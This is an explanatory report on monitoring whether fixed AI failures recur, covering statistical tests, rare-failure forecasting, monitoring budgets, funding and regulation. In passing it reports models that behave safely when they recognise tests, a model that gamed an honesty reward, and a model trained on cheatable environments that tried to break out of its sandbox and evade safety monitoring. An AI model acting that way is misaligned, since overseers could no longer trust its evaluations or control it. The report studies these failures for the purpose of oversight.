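Someone has to decide whether each dose was really dangerous. Hospitals face a similar problem when they monitor software that predicts diagnoses or risks, because the true answer for a patient often arrives late or is expensive to obtain. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequence of statistical tests that use as few of these true answers, or labels, as possible.

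The first tests compare data from before and after release to look for changes, such as older patients or a disease becoming more common. If staff find a change, they test whether the software's performance has dropped by more than an agreed amount. They then look for groups of patients for whom the software has become worse, collect more labels from those groups and adjust the model. Some of the first tests need no labels. The dosage company could likewise notice from its records that conversations were getting longer, and read more of them before any failure appeared.

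Many of the comparisons can use a permutation test, which makes few assumptions about the data. The analyst measures the difference between the two periods, then randomly shuffles the cases between the periods, perhaps 1,000 times, and measures the difference after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

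Dolin and colleagues describe two ways to save labels. Analysts can use a substitute that arrives sooner, such as whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days instead of 90, or they can choose which cases to label. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) develops a test for analysts who have plenty of cases but can label only a limited number. They label one case at a time and decide after each whether to stop. According to Dolin and colleagues, some of whom worked on that method, it is better at detecting real differences with the same number of labels and still controls the error rate. A pharmacist couldn't achieve this just by reading the most suspicious conversations first, because those conversations would have a higher failure rate than ordinary traffic.

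The paper is an argument for a way of working and contains no experiments. It also excludes language models, whose varying replies and invented facts raise problems that its framework doesn't yet cover. Searching many patient groups for the worst decline will also turn up apparent declines by chance. A hundred separate tests at the 5% level would produce about five even if nothing had changed, so the analyst has to correct for the number of groups.

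The proposal also needs adapting before a company can use it to check a safety fix. Its performance tests assume that the software is still good enough and raise an alarm only if the data contradict this, which rarely happens with few labels. Suppose the dosage company tolerates one dangerous dose in 1,000 conversations but the true rate is one in 100. If a pharmacist labels 100 conversations, there is a 37% chance that all will be safe. After a known failure, the company should instead assume that the hazard remains until evidence shows that the rate has fallen below its limit. If it had too few labels to show this, it would have to keep monitoring.

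### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations is too rare to test for directly before releasing a fix. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring how close a model comes to failing. It estimates the chance that a request will produce a harmful reply, called the request's elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it did. One request may produce the reply once in a million attempts, and another, worded differently, once in ten thousand.

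The method uses the most dangerous requests in a small test to extrapolate how dangerous the worst request in a larger set would be. Suppose the worst of 100 requests elicits a harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent for the worst of 10,000 will be about −2.67, or one harmful reply in roughly 460 attempts. For the worst of 100,000, it will be about −1.78, or one in 60. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test, using a result from the statistics of extreme events.

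One method for forecasting rare failures from a small test was tried on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When a test of 900 requests was used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A developer could use such forecasts to spot a fix that leaves too little margin, but they are too imprecise for certifying that a hazard is gone.

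Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating replies. The calculation leaves out replies that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller test, the researchers generated hundreds of replies for some requests and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

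Jones and colleagues suggest using the same measure for monitoring after release. If an update raised the highest elicitation probability in the dosage company's sample from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the company could respond before any user received the dangerous dose, which is earlier than it could by counting failures.

Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities efficiently by altering a model's internal signals as it runs, so that harmful replies become common, and then correcting for the alteration. Suppose the altered model produces 50 harmful replies in 500 attempts, each 1,000 times as likely as in the original model. Each then counts as one-thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

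The study's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For comparison, the study also sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Single most likely reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
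| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge labelled the replies, and its errors matter a great deal at rates this low. A judge that wrongly labelled one safe reply in 1,000 as harmful would report about ten harmful replies in every 10,000, even from a model that gave none. These are also small models whose internal signals anyone can alter, whereas only the developer of a commercial chatbot can alter its signals.

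*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare failures of AI agents on a fixed task, notes that the earlier approach needs examples of the failure to build the unsafe version, and these may be hard to find. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of resources. The estimates varied widely with the model and the set of requests, so a company can't reuse one after changing either.

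OpenAI has taken a more direct approach to less rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model and replace its last reply with one from the new model. They then count the failures in the new replies to forecast the failure rate after release. *The Core Methodology*, a summary of the work, gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5, so the method would detect a large fall in failures but not a small one.

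This method needs no further messages from the recorded user, unlike a replay of a whole conversation. But in a long conversation, the new model is continuing from everything the old one said. If the dosage chatbot gradually becomes less cautious as its own replies build up, the test may show how the new model continues after the old one's mistakes, not whether it would make them itself. The method also becomes less informative as failures get rarer, because it still depends on observing them.

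### When the assumptions fail

The calculations above mostly treat conversations as independent, but one person may have many similar conversations in a week. If 30,000 safe conversations come from 3,000 people with ten each, and each person's conversations always turn out alike, the company has only 3,000 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. Failures can also cluster when a news story or a faulty update affects many users at once.

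The monthly counts for Waymo's test cars had 2.03 times the variance expected by chance, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty by the square root of that ratio, about 1.4. With the same correction, the fall from 40 failures to 20 would no longer be significant at the 5% level, which requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard deviations. The difference is about 2.6 standard deviations before the correction and about 1.8 after it.

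Users also change their behaviour after a fix. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the question until the chatbot answers. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a person who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Other people may give up, and because the remaining conversations are easier, the failure rate falls without the chatbot becoming safer. Jones and colleagues didn't test these changes, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

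The model may change during monitoring. If the company combines 10,000 safe conversations from each of three versions, it can claim a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the latest version only if it has good reason to think that the updates couldn't affect medication advice. Otherwise, the limit for that version is 3 in 10,000. A company that releases a new version every week and samples 20,000 conversations from each can't get a limit below 1.5 in 10,000 for any single version. To show that a rarer failure has stopped, it would have to sample more conversations or update the model less often.

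Running more tests doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the company's tests and always answers those safely. Out of 30,000 tests without a failure, only 3,000 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and the company can't tell this from the tests alone. OpenAI reports that models have become better at recognising tests. It also says that evidence from real use is less vulnerable to this problem, but that outside evaluators generally can't get it because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats can be a useful starting point for outsiders, though they don't represent a company's own traffic.

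Before releasing a fix, a developer can write down the failure rate it expects and later compare it with the rate in real use. This checks many of these assumptions together. If the dosage company forecasts one dangerous dose in 10,000 long conversations and then finds ten, at least one of its assumptions was wrong. The comparison wouldn't show which one, but the company would know it couldn't stop monitoring yet.

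## Who pays for the monitoring, and why does it end?

The developer usually pays for recurrence monitoring and in most cases can stop it at any time. The costs are computing, human review, engineering upkeep, data storage and delayed releases. Companies publish figures mainly for computing, but for a rare failure the reviewers' time can easily cost several times as much.

### An illustrative budget

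Suppose the dosage chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations a day, averaging 3,000 tokens each. A monitoring model that reads all 3 billion tokens at $0.50 per million costs $1,500 a day. With the error rates used earlier for a rare failure, it raises about 1,090 alerts a day, of which only 90 are real. A pharmacist might need ten minutes per alert to read the conversation, check the drug's label and record a decision. Reviewing the alerts would take about 180 hours a day, or six hours each for 30 people. At $60 an hour, the review would cost $10,900 a day, about seven times as much as the computing.

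A model at half the price would save the company $750 a day, while halving the rate of false alarms would save about $5,000 a day. The second check described earlier would save even more. If the model that rereads the alerts costs $10 per million tokens, rereading 1,090 conversations costs about $33 and leaves the pharmacists with 96 alerts. The table shows both versions of the budget. All prices are invented.

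| Daily cost | Assumption | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Prices as above | $1,500 | $1,533 |
| Human review | Ten minutes per alert at $60 an hour | $10,900 | $960 |
| Engineering upkeep | One engineer at $250,000 a year | $685 | $685 |
| Data storage | A year of text at two cents per gigabyte a month | $3 | $3 |
| Total | | $13,088 | $3,181 |

The second check raises precision from about 8% to about 90% and cuts the total cost by three-quarters. The company pays about $37 for each dangerous dose it finds, down from $145, but it misses four or five more dangerous doses a day.

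Storing conversations means being responsible for hundreds of millions of private exchanges, some about health, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. That responsibility is a larger burden than the storage itself, which looks almost free because text takes up little space. An engineer must also check the monitor's coverage after every product change, plant test cases and repair whatever breaks. The engineer's work is the easiest item to cut because the monitor will keep running for a while without maintenance.

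Monitoring for one known failure can cost much less than this, because it only has to cover the conditions where that failure occurs. The chatbot has about 14,000 long medication conversations a day. Even at 15,000 tokens each, a model could read them all for about $107, and the same false-alarm rate would produce about 14 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The company would still need a way to find these conversations and would miss dangerous doses in short ones.

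The table leaves out delayed releases, which could cost more than everything in it. If a new version would bring in an extra $100,000 a day, postponing it for a week to investigate a rise in dangerous doses would cost $700,000, which is more than the computing costs for a year.

### What companies have published

No AI company appears to publish what it spends on recurrence monitoring. The closest published figures cover safety filters and general monitoring of agents.

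Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that look for jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% for the 2026 version. Extra refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

Most of the saving came from checking in stages, much as OpenAI does for some of its agents' activity. The first stage, called a probe, needs very little extra computing because it reuses signals the model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the new system, reports a 40-fold cut in computing compared with a classifier that read every reply alongside its request.

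A company watching for a repeated failure could check in stages too, but it might not save as much. The probe works because requests for help with weapons tend to produce recognisable signals inside the model. A chatbot that gets a dose wrong may produce no such signal, since nothing in the request or the reply looks hostile.

OpenAI's agent monitoring takes far more computing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published a month after linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach, estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. The share varies widely between kinds of work. The system's later stages examine an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than a single exchange.

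The total cost of monitoring is unknown because OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. According to a separate disclosure, by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. If the 20% estimate applied to this work, monitoring would add about $120 a day for that researcher. But the estimate came from training and evaluation, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

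OpenAI has not said how much the delays cost either. It paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer, held back its largest planned run, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic has been more specific about staff. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a large security effort in early April, before the incidents it disclosed in July. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. At the salary in the illustrative budget, three months of those engineers' time would cost about $9 million. Only part of this work was monitoring, and the effort was meant to strengthen defences in general, not to follow up one fix.

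The same post contains the best real-world evidence that human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's automated monitors check its training environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules a model practises on, for flaws that reward cheating. A person has to decide what to do about each flagged environment. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were building up faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. A company that saves money on reviewers may therefore leave some failures unfixed even after its monitor has caught them.

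### What discourages companies from monitoring

Rao and colleagues group some of the obstacles under incentives and others under resources, based on what participants said in NIST's workshops. These statements are anonymous and come from people with an interest in the subject, so we can't tell from them how common each problem is.

Several comments concern competitive pressure. One participant said that companies won't build monitoring until customers want it, because customers otherwise have no reason to pay for the extra feature. Another complained that AI companies keep a "move fast and break things" attitude even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Someone choosing between two health chatbots can compare their prices and answers, but can't see whether either company still reads a sample of conversations. A company that drops its monitoring therefore saves money without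 losing customers, at least until something goes wrong.

Administrative burden can also discourage people. One participant described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the full rules on human-subjects research. If a company takes months to approve a study of real conversations after a fix, it will miss the period when it most needs the data.

Participants mentioned the cost of comprehensive monitoring, especially for agents that work on one task for a long time, and the extra expense when a person has to be involved. Some thought companies might avoid monitoring because of its cost. The survey also cites a prediction that developers of agents may have to accept a "monitorability tax", in the form of slightly weaker models or higher running costs, to keep the agents' reasoning readable. OpenAI's 20% is a similar cost, but it covers the monitors rather than keeping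 the reasoning readable.

Participants also found it hard to hire qualified experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could have blind spots and be overconfident. More money helps only slowly. The dosage company could rent more computing power within minutes, but it might need months to find pharmacists who can also judge a chatbot's replies.

### Why a watch lapses

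Monitoring looks wasteful after a successful fix. If the dosage failure has stopped, every alert is false. Even with two checks, the company spends about $2,300 a day, or roughly $850,000 a year, and its pharmacists confirm no dangerous doses. If the failure has a one in five chance of returning in any given year, then in four years out of five, on average, the manager who approves the budget will see a large bill and no dangerous doses caught. The monitoring may still be worth the money because of the harm it would prevent in a year when the failure returns, but nobody can identify the patients who would have been harmed.

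The people working on a fix also move on. Anthropic set strict conditions that each team had to meet before its engineers returned to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer. This is better than sending everyone back on a fixed date, because it ties the end of the effort to its results. But conditions for finishing a repair don't determine who will look for the failure afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged that its effort had overlooked evaluations, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place.

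Software teams often end an incident review with a list of follow-up tasks, called action items. The share they complete would be a useful measure of how long attention lasts after an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic described many such tasks in August, but their posts give no completion rate, which the companies could calculate from their ticketing systems. They should count recurring tasks separately, because someone can set up a weekly check, mark the task as done and stop running the check a month later.

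Monitoring may also stop when the company moves to a new model. The old model's monitoring budget ends with the model, and the new team may assume that better training has fixed the old failure. Even if it has, confirming this requires a sample of real conversations, which the new team may not have budgeted for.

Finding a recurrence can also be expensive. The company may have to delay a release, tell customers, explain why its first fix failed and hand over the evidence in a lawsuit. If it stops looking, it has nothing to report. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that companies lack incentives to report incidents and that some have reasons to keep socially useful information to themselves. This is a good explanation of why a company might stop monitoring, but it isn't evidence that any particular company stopped for this reason. A company has more reason to keep monitoring if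 outsiders are likely to find the failure first, since it would then have to explain both the harm and why it wasn't looking.

Commercial pressure affects even companies that have publicly committed to monitoring. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost of its new monitoring on to customers. The Next Web notes that the company was preparing to go public and did not expect to make a profit before 2030. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

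### Other ways to pay

The table compares six ways to fund monitoring after a fix. They differ mainly in who can end the work and who decides what becomes public.

| Source of money | Who controls it | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own budget | The developer's managers | None |
| Reviewer paid by the developer under a settlement | The developer pays, but a court can enforce the terms | Moderate, until the settlement ends |
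| Public institute | Government and parliament | High, but the institute needs access from the developer |
| Levy on developers | A regulator or another public body | High if the developer can't choose the reviewer or withhold payment |
| Insurance condition | The insurer, through its terms and premiums | Moderate, because the developer can change insurer |
| Work by journalists, users and local bodies | Whoever does the work | High, but with little access |

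When a developer pays for its own monitoring, its staff can act the same day on what they find in the logs. Outside funding is more useful for checking the developer's figures and for continuing the monitoring after the developer has lost interest.

A settlement like the one in Meta's housing case requires the company to pay for the monitoring, and a court can enforce it. The reviewer may still hope for more work from the company it is reviewing, so it helps if the other party to the settlement has to approve the choice of reviewer. Payment in kind, such as METR's free use of OpenAI's models, raises a similar concern.

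Public institutes avoid this problem, but their budgets are small. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the salary assumed above, that would pay Anthropic's 150 engineers for about three months. A bill in Congress would give the center $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because he couldn't yet say exactly what the center would require. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told lawmakers that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

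Britain spends more. DSIT, the country's science and technology ministry, allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Inflation will reduce what that fixed amount buys. Both institutes also have to pay for research and for testing new models, so only a small part of either budget could go towards following up old fixes.

Developers have found the institutes' work useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two teams with materially improving the security of its systems. But public money makes an institute dependent on politicians. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and that the White House had removed the center's new leader after four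 days. An institute in that position could find that a fix had failed and be unable to tell the public.

A levy could provide steadier money. Each developer would pay a public body according to its revenue or number of users, and that body would choose the reviewers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is already funded by fees on the firms it regulates. Developers would have a reason to lobby for a smaller levy or a friendlier regulator, but none could end the review of its own product by refusing to pay. A flat fee would be hardest on small companies, so the rate should rise with the number of people a failure could affect.

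An insurer could require a developer to monitor a known failure for a year after the fix, or charge more if the developer didn't. The insurer should take the monitoring seriously because its own money would be at stake. But it would care mainly about harms that lead to claims. Someone who never learns that Grok made a sexualised picture of them won't sue, so an insurer has little financial reason to look for such pictures. It might also prefer to keep bad results confidential.

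Developers don't pay the journalists, users and local bodies that monitor their systems, which makes the findings more credible. Reuters paid the reporters who retested Grok, and Austin's school district paid for the staff time and bus cameras that caught Waymo's taxis. Such monitoring usually ends when the story or the local danger does. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may not report problems if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

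Those harmed sometimes ask the developer to pay. After the July breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. That is ten times CAISI's annual budget. But the request was for defences in general, and a one-off payment would not oblige anyone to keep checking OpenAI's fixes.

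### Would prevention be a better use of the money?

A monitor finds a failure after it has happened, so one could argue that the money should go towards preventing failures. Anthropic's August post supports this view well by pointing out that containment and monitoring can catch dangerous actions but don't address why a model took them.

To study one possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the models might have behaved differently on real systems. Still, the experiment suggests that repairing flawed training environments could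 prevent several kinds of failure at once, while a recurrence monitor checks for only one.

But Anthropic needed monitoring to find many of those environments. Its monitors had caught models cheating in some of the 80, and quality reviews had identified the others. Without that evidence, its engineers would have had to guess what to prevent. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April, the company stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating and broken tasks.

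Rao and colleagues similarly argue that monitoring released systems can improve both the design and the tests before the next release. Prevention also fails sometimes. Anthropic believes its work in the spring may have averted worse incidents, but it acknowledges that some flawed environments got through and may have contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. A company that had spent its whole budget on prevention, with nothing left for monitoring, would learn of such a failure from the people it harmed.

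The argument for prevention is much stronger when monitoring keeps finding the same problem. If the dosage company's pharmacists confirm 86 dangerous doses every day, the company learns little by paying them to confirm another 86 tomorrow. It should restrict medication advice, move most of the review money to a better fix, and keep reviewing a sample large enough to show whether that fix works.

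## What do laws and company policies require, and what is disclosed?

A law could require a developer to report a dangerous failure, fix it, check later that the fix still works, and publish the result. Most of the rules in the table below require some form of reporting, but none requires a developer to tell the public whether a particular fix lasted.

| Rule | Report the failure? | Correct it? | Check the correction later? | Publish the result? |
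|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (main duties from December 2027) | Yes, if the harm is serious | Yes | Only as part of general monitoring | No |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models (in force) | Yes, if the harm is serious | Developers must reduce large-scale risks | Only as part of general monitoring | Summaries at most |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Yes, for a narrow set of incidents | Only as the developer's own policy provides | Only as the developer's own policy provides | The policy, but not results for each fix |
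| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, within 72 hours | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| US rules for medical devices (in force) | Yes, for serious injuries and some malfunctions | Yes | Yes, by the manufacturer | Injury reports and recalls, but not the check |

### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets some of its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants. Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The dosage chatbot would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale.

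Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider (usually the developer) that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities what action it has taken. A correction must bring the whole system into line with the Act, so a fix that stops only the reported example may not be enough.

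Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report one, but 10 days for a death and two for major infrastructure disruption. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Keeping a copy of the faulty version would also give the provider a baseline for measuring whether the fix worked.

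A near miss doesn't count as a serious incident. If the family in the dosage example noticed the error before anyone took the pills, the company would not have to report it under Article 73, although Article 20 could still require a correction.

Article 72 is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to monitor whether a failure returns after a fix. Providers must actively and systematically collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This should reveal a returning failure if the provider collects and examines the relevant data. But the article doesn't require providers to follow up past failures separately or to publish what they find.

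Each provider must base this monitoring on a written plan. The original wording, reproduced in *Article 72*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus replaced the template with guidance, according to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). Companies now have more freedom to design monitoring that suits their product, but their plans may be harder to compare. The guidance could still recommend that each provider list its past corrective actions and say how it will check them.

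The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), less than a week before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The requirements for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2028.

The start date of the monitoring and reporting duties is less certain. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as having applied to some Annex I products since 2 August 2026. The uncertainty may arise because these articles are in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements. Even if that date is right, the monitoring duty would have little practical effect for now, because it is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The reporting duty would matter more, because a company can report a death before those requirements apply.

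### General-purpose models in Europe

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, track serious incidents, and report them to the Commission's AI Office along with possible corrective measures. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

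Developers can show that they comply with EU law by signing and following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

This schedule is useful while engineers work on a fix, because they must keep explaining what they have found. But the regular updates stop when the developer considers the incident resolved, which is when monitoring for recurrence should begin. If the failure returned a year later, the developer would have to report it again only if the new harm was serious enough.

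The code requires signatories to keep monitoring models after release and to update their risk assessments when something important changes. The return of a fixed failure could trigger such an update. The developer sends the full assessment to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders may therefore not learn of the change.

It is also unclear how far these rules apply to models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's July incident involved one model that customers could use, but a similar failure could happen with a model that its developer has never released.

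### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of the models. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

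The law defines such an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

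An overdose recommended by the dosage chatbot would fall outside this definition, even if the user died. OpenAI's July incident is harder to classify. Nobody was injured, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation, though not one designed to make them escape. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much catastrophic risk their behaviour showed. The warnings in May and June were even less likely to qualify, so California's reporting rule probably wouldn't have involved the state before the first repair.

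When an incident qualifies, the developer must give its date, describe it, explain why it qualifies and say whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't require the report to describe the fix. Starting in 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary of the reports without identifying the companies, so readers won't be able to tell whether two similar incidents happened at the same company.

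SB 53 can still make a promise to monitor enforceable. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and could be penalised, for example, if it promised to measure a repaired safeguard every month for a year but stopped after two months. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less, because it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a commitment to "appropriate" monitoring.

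New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

### Medical devices

US rules for medical devices go further than these AI laws because they require manufacturers to check their corrections. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale and continues to regulate manufacturers afterwards. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI in medical imaging, lists manufacturers' duties to monitor harmful events, report corrections and removals, and recall products that don't meet requirements.

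A medical device manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The malfunction rule would cover some near misses that Europe's serious-incident rule does not. If the dosage chatbot were a medical device, its manufacturer might have to report a dangerous recommendation even if a pharmacist caught it in time.

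The FDA's quality rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, since February 2026. It requires device manufacturers to investigate why a product failed, act to prevent a recurrence and review whether the action worked. They must also check that the correction hasn't made the device unsafe in another way. The standard doesn't set how long manufacturers must monitor the device afterward or how many cases they must examine, so a manufacturer could still do too little. Manufacturers keep the review in their own records, which FDA inspectors can ask to see but patients can't.

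For recalls, the FDA expects "effectiveness checks" to confirm that customers received the recall notice and acted on it. These checks are necessary, but they measure how widely a fix has spread rather than whether it works. The quarterly counts of Tesla cars with the Autopilot remedy have the same limitation.

The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device after it goes on sale. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) gives heart implants and automated insulin systems as examples of high-risk devices for which the agency may require long-term safety data. Such a study could test whether a fix had lasted, but it is required only if the FDA orders it.

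In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the guidance recommends manufacturers have a plan to monitor performance after release and respond to changes. Such guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers must still report injuries and malfunctions under older rules.

Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each kind of change and how the manufacturer will test it, so regression tests would fit well there. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that a plan was reported for only 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. This figure doesn't measure how many companies test their updates properly, because a manufacturer that doesn't expect to change its software has little need for a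 plan.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

The frameworks that California now requires began as voluntary policies. At or around a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and a few others joined later. Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published.

Researchers scored each company's framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant the company didn't mention the subject, 50% that it covered the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that its commitment was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the results. Overall scores ranged from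 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Several criteria concern whether a company keeps checking that its safeguards work. The table shows how the companies did on them.

| Commitment | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor whether safeguards stay effective (combined score) | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | Six scored 10% or less |
| Let outsiders review how the company monitors its safeguards | OpenAI, 50% | Eight scored 0% |
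| Let outsiders repeat the tests of safeguards | Anthropic, 50% | Ten scored 10% or less |
| Allow outside evaluators to report without interference | None | All scored 0% |

The companies did better at promising to check whether a model had become more dangerous. Anthropic scored 64% on this and based its testing schedule on both elapsed time and increases in computing. Naver promised a new evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Tests like these can show that a model needs stronger safeguards, but not that an existing safeguard has stopped working.

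Even the better promises leave a lot to the companies' judgement. For models that need its stronger safeguards, Anthropic committed to specifying in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable. This makes a bad result harder to explain away. Anthropic also committed to "define a process for reviewing the system's performance on a reasonable cadence", but it could consider either a weekly or a yearly review reasonable. Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and Meta wrote that it would use observations of released models to assess whether its safeguards were adequate. Neither commitment gives a number of tests or a date.

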